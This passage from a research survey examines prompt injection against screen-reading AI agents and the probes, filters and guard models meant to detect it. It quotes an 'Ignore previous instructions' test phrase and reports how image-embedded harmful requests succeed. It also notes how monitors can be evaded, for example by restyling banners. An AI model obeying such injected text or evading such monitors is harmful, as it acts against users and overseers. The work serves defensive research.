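In conversations, the probes' scores depended more on the style of the text than on its tags. In one example, a model's written reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, text written like a user's message had a Userness of 76 to 88% even inside tool tags.

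Ye and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts behaviour. They placed one fixed command in web pages, introduced it in 212 different ways, and measured the average Userness of the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% of the time in the highest. Higher scores also went with more success among introductions that claimed the same source, so the probe measured more than the claimed source. But the introductions could have separately affected the score and whether the agent obeyed. A stronger test would change the activations along the probe's direction while keeping the text fixed.

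As future work, Ye and colleagues propose using a role probe as a monitor that raises an alarm when text from a tool has high Userness. False alarms could be common, since a harmless web page may quote a customer's email or a forum question that sounds just like a user.

The original tests used only typed text. To extend the method to images, researchers could place the same picture of a sentence in a user's message and in a tool's output, then average the probe's Userness score over the image patches that cover the sentence. If role confusion helps to explain why models obey typed injections more often than pictured ones, pictured commands should have lower Userness scores than typed ones.

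Image tokens can reflect the user's request only if the request comes before the image, and *Encoded but Unused* (2026) notes that in most current VLMs the question comes after. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the object a task was about could be decoded from image tokens with probes if the task came before the image. Probe accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when the preceding text only described objects or was missing. An agent that receives the user's request before a screenshot could therefore encode how a sentence in the screenshot relates to the request in the image tokens covering that sentence.

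### Probes for injected banners

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a linear probe on activations from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to detect injected instructions in screenshots. They made the injections by drawing banners with instructions on pictures of real websites. The probe had an AUC of 0.998, so a random screenshot with an injection scored higher than a random clean one 99.8% of the time. At a threshold that caught 95% of the injections, it flagged 0.5% of the clean screenshots. If one in 1,000 screenshots had an injection, only about 16% of the screenshots it flagged would contain one.

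To find out what the probe had learned, the researchers replaced the banner's content but kept its place, colour and font. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing each banner from clean screenshots, and for ranking the injected instruction above that banner. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Content of the banner | Banner against clean screenshots | Injection against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 0.998 | – |
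| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Plain colour, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish an injection from gibberish, so it mostly detected added writing of a certain style. It may also have responded somewhat to meaning, since the injection scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, but the researchers used only five different harmless texts. If 5% of harmless screenshots contained a notice that the probe scored like an injected banner, the share of alarms that were real would fall from 16% to about 2%. An earlier harmless banner with a different colour, length and wording hardly set off the probe, so an attacker might escape detection by changing the banner's style.

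The probe's labels recorded only that an injection was in the screenshot, not whether the model obeyed it.

A probe trained on typed injections did no better than chance on the banners, with an AUC of 0.512. Typed injections lengthen the prompt, while a banner in the picture hardly changes its length. A simple classifier given only the position in the task and the prompt's length, including its change from the clean version, identified the typed injections perfectly. The probe may therefore have learned signs of length, so its failure on banners doesn't show that the model lacks a shared representation of typed and pictured instructions.

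*PVDetector* (2026) uses activations to detect requests that violate an agent's policy. On two VLMs, it detected every malicious command written in an image. This result is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate on harmless writing, because a detector that flagged every image would do equally well. The test images combined phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" with requests that broke the policy, so the detector may have responded to the forbidden subject rather than to the authority the command claimed.

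The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe whose alarm triggers extra reasoning instead of blocking the agent. A false alarm then delays the agent, but it can still finish the task.

### Distance between an image and its text

A predictor outside the agent would be useful for closed models, whose activations are not available. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, used separate models that place images and text in a shared space, as CLIP does. They compared a picture of some text with the same text in typed form. With both vectors scaled to length 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them, the distance is

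$$d=\lVert v_{\text{image}}-v_{\text{text}}\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

The researchers rendered 1,000 harmful requests as images in 12 font sizes and gave them to four VLMs, with a typed instruction to follow the text in the image. With larger fonts, embedding distances were generally smaller and the VLMs complied more often. The correlation between distance and compliance ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the VLM and the embedding model.

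These correlations each rest on only 12 averages, one for each font size, so they don't show that the distance can predict what a model will do with a particular image. They also depend heavily on the smallest fonts, which the models could hardly read. Once text is legible, a smaller distance does not reliably mean more compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 1.2% to 21.6% between 6 and 10 pixels. Between 10 and 28 pixels, the distance measured with one embedding model kept falling, from 1.192 to 1.090, but compliance also fell, to 18.0%.

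The distance also failed to predict which kinds of attack would succeed more often. In the group with the smallest average distance, 1.07, no pictured request succeeded against GPT-4o, while 38.4% succeeded in a group with an average of 1.12. Because the distance is computed outside the target model, it cannot explain why the same 20-pixel images worked 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 73.8% of the time on Mistral Large 3.

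Distance is better suited to checking whether small, blurred or rotated writing is legible, though it is imperfect for that too. Rotating the text by 30 degrees and blurring it moderately gave similar distances (1.150 and 1.162), but rotation halved Mistral's compliance to 37.7%, while blur left it at 73.5%. A monitor would also need a transcript of the text to compute the distance. In the experiment, the user's typed message instructed the models to follow the image, so the results show whether they refused harmful requests, not whether they would follow image text without being told to.

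### Transcribing the screenshot

If a monitor needs a transcript anyway, it could just run a text filter on it. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, transcribed screenshots with DeepSeek-OCR and ran five text filters on the transcripts. The best filter, PromptArmor, uses a language model to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction. It caught 29% of attacks with almost no false alarms.

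Three of the eight attack types relied on altered pixels instead of readable words, so a transcript was unlikely to reveal them. Across the other five types, PromptArmor detected an average of 46% of attacks, while GPT-4o, given the screenshots directly, detected an average of 88%.

Poor transcription explains only part of the difference. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave PromptArmor the exact text of injected pop-ups, it caught 1% of them, probably because extra wording obscured the instructions. GPT-4o caught 75% from screenshots. PromptArmor caught 92% of instructions in nearly transparent page elements when given the exact text, but only 39% when given transcripts made by Du, Fang and colleagues. The transcription program probably missed faint writing, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

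Text filters also work less well when an injection's instructions are less explicit. After Liu, Wang and colleagues rewrote injected posts to remove explicit instructions but keep the posts' purpose, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

In the same benchmark, GPT-4o flagged only 2 of 722 harmless screenshots. If it caught 88% of injections and one in 1,000 screenshots contained an injection, about a quarter of its alarms would be real, though two errors are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate precisely. SnapGuard, a faster detector that combines transcription with simple visual statistics, caught 66% of all attacks but flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. At the same injection rate, about one in 200 of its alarms would be real.

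Transcription with DeepSeek-OCR took an average of 79 seconds per screenshot. SnapGuard's simpler text-recognition program took less than two seconds, so a transcript filter does not have to be slow. The verbalization lens could not replace the transcript because it does not distinguish written words from objects.

### Comparing the text with the user's request

Whether text on a page should influence an agent depends on the user's request, so even a perfect transcript of the text is not enough to decide. The notice "Choose the cheapest room" fits a request for budget accommodation but conflicts with a request for a suite. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) built a test of this relation with 9,954 pairs of screenshots and typed requests. They edited real web pages to include text that conflicted with the request, agreed with it or was unrelated to it. For 6,168 of the conflicting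 texts, they also made a matched version with text in the same style and place that agreed with the request.

Six VLMs acted as guards for a web agent and judged whether any text on the page would divert the agent from the request. The table shows the percentage of pages flagged by each model, for four of the six.

| Guard model | Conflicting text | Harmless text | Matching twin |
|---|---|---|---|
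| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.4 | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 48.2 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 42.1 | 17.6 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 63.4 | 47.7 | 60.2 |

The harmless pages all contained added text, so unaltered pages would probably cause fewer false alarms. Five of the six models cited the added text in 78 to 97% of their false alarms. They had found the relevant words but had not compared them properly with the request. The sixth, Gemma 3, mostly flagged ordinary parts of the page.

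Lee and Choi separately tested how well models compare quoted text with the request. For each injection that a model had caught, they wrote a new request that endorsed the text the model had quoted. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped its objection in 99.9% of cases, but Qwen3-VL in only 58.7%. Qwen3-VL's rate rose to 73.1% when the researchers split the task into steps, first reducing the quoted text to a command and then comparing that command with the request. But this also raised its false alarms on the matching twins from 19.8% to 33.1%, perhaps because it treated any difference from the request as a conflict.

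These guards assess whether text should influence the agent. To detect whether it does, a monitor must examine the agent's activations, written reasoning or actions.

### Training that changes authority

Switching off reading heads or deleting text directions from the residual stream removes the words along with any instruction in them. That could suit a model that only has to name objects. An agent that uses a screen has to read menus, prices and error messages. It becomes less safe if it cannot tell "Archive" from "Delete", so it needs an edit that changes which text it obeys without impairing its ability to read.

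In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (September 2026), Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar tried to achieve this through training. Each of their 7,192 examples contained a typed system instruction, such as a rule to answer in exactly three paragraphs, and a user's request, which conflicted with the instruction in half of the examples. The model earned a reward for following the system instruction when the two conflicted and the request when they were compatible, and a program checked the result. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL on typed requests, pictures of the same requests, or an equal mix.

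None of the training examples concerned safety, but the main tests used harmful requests. The first test showed the request plainly in an image. The second replaced some of the request's words with others and explained in the typed prompt how to restore them. The third mirrored the writing. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models fully carried out. In all columns after the first, the models were given a system prompt with safety rules.

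| Model and test | Untrained, no safety prompt | Untrained | Typed training | Pictured training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, plain image | 28.0 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion, replaced words | 29.0 | 27.0 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 billion, mirrored | 11.2 | 21.6 | 29.2 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| 8 billion, plain image | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion, replaced words | 13.2 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
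| 8 billion, mirrored | 24.3 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 19.3 | 15.3 |

Typed training clearly carried over to the test with replaced words. Adding pictures helped the smaller model further, but the larger model's scores on this test did not differ significantly among the three kinds of training. Training on pictures alone also carried over to typed text. It raised the larger model's score on a typed test of conflicting instructions from 49.3% to 60.7%, while typed training raised it to 68.8% and mixed training to 68.1%.

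Mirrored writing produced the worst results. Typed training made the smaller model more likely to carry out mirrored requests, and all three trained versions of the larger model did worse than the untrained version with the safety prompt. The table excludes requests that a model failed to decode, and in the larger model these fell from 22.8% to between 3.4% and 4.8% after training. The trained versions were therefore scored on requests that the untrained version had failed to decode. Improving a model's reading can thus expose it to harmful instructions that it has not learned to resist.

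The training also made the larger model complete fewer of the harmless requests in a typed safety test. The share fell from 91.2% to 77.6% after typed training, 82.8% after pictured training and 87.2% after mixed training. Its MMLU score fell from 81.5% to 76.0% after typed training and 79.1% after mixed training, but did not fall after pictured training.

The exact success rates are less reliable than the comparisons between methods. In three repeated runs, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model without the safety prompt carried out 29 to 31% of the requests with replaced words, compared with 13.2% in the main test. The AI judge agreed with human ratings on 80 of 100 answers and missed 12 of the 43 that people considered harmful.

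An additional experiment with the smaller model shows that conflict examples matter. Sansoterra and colleagues trained a version only on pictured requests that agreed with the system instruction, and this practice in reading requests from pictures was evidently not enough for the harder tests. The model resisted every harmful request in a plain image but carried out 22.6% of those with replaced words and 24.2% of the mirrored ones.

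Unlike the edits that delete text, mixed training left the larger model's visual abilities almost unchanged. Its score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, fell from 72.9% to 72.6%, and it decoded mirrored writing better than before. The training therefore changed which instructions the model followed without removing its ability to read.

However, this training did not teach the models to ignore outside content. In every pictured example, the image contained the user's own request, and the system prompt told the models to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. Under OpenAI's rule, an instruction on a web page has no authority of its own. An injected instruction to open an unrelated page may not violate any system instruction, so a model trained this way could still obey it. The test with web agents does not show whether it would, because the harmful requests in that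 test came from the user. Mixed training reduced the share of those requests that the agent completed from 23.2% to 18.0%.

Such training could even make injections more effective. Half of the examples rewarded the model for following a compatible request, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on harmless requests shown in images made image injections more successful. A training set for screen-reading agents would need screenshots that contain outside instructions, along with typed requests that authorise those instructions only some of the time.

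The models' written reasoning did not reliably predict what they would do. After mixed training, all 500 of the larger model's answers to the test with replaced words included reasoning about how the system prompt related to the user's request, up from 475 before training. In some failures, the model identified the conflict but complied anyway. A monitor that checked only for such reasoning would have missed these cases.

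### Testing whether authority can be edited alone

An experiment on activations could test whether a model represents the authority of a text separately from its meaning. Training cannot show this because it changes many parts of a network at once. Each screenshot in the experiment would contain a harmless note, such as "Answer 'pear'". In one condition, the user's typed message would tell the agent to follow the note. In the other, it would mention the note without authorising it, for example by asking for a translation. The message would come before the screenshot so that it could affect the image tokens. The average difference in activations between the two conditions, over many notes and many wordings of the message, would give a candidate direction for authority.

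The researchers would then subtract this direction while the model processed new notes, and compare the result with an edit that removes reading. If authority has its own code, the two edits should have different effects:

| Test | Reading removed | Authority alone removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the note | Fails | Still works |
| Explain what the note asks the reader to do | Fails | Still works |
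| Obey the note when the user has not authorised it | Stops | Stops |
| Obey the same words typed by the user | Uncertain | Still works |

The second row checks that the model still recognises the note as an instruction, since otherwise the edit would have removed part of the note's meaning. The last row checks that the edit has not made the model less likely to follow instructions in general. Adding the direction should also make the model follow a note that it would otherwise ignore. Random directions of the same size should neither stop the model from following a note nor make it follow one.

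Even if the edit worked, subtracting the direction from every screenshot would also stop the agent from following instructions the user had authorised, such as the steps for completing a form. The edit would have to act only on unauthorised text, so it would still depend on reliably comparing the text on the screen with the user's request.
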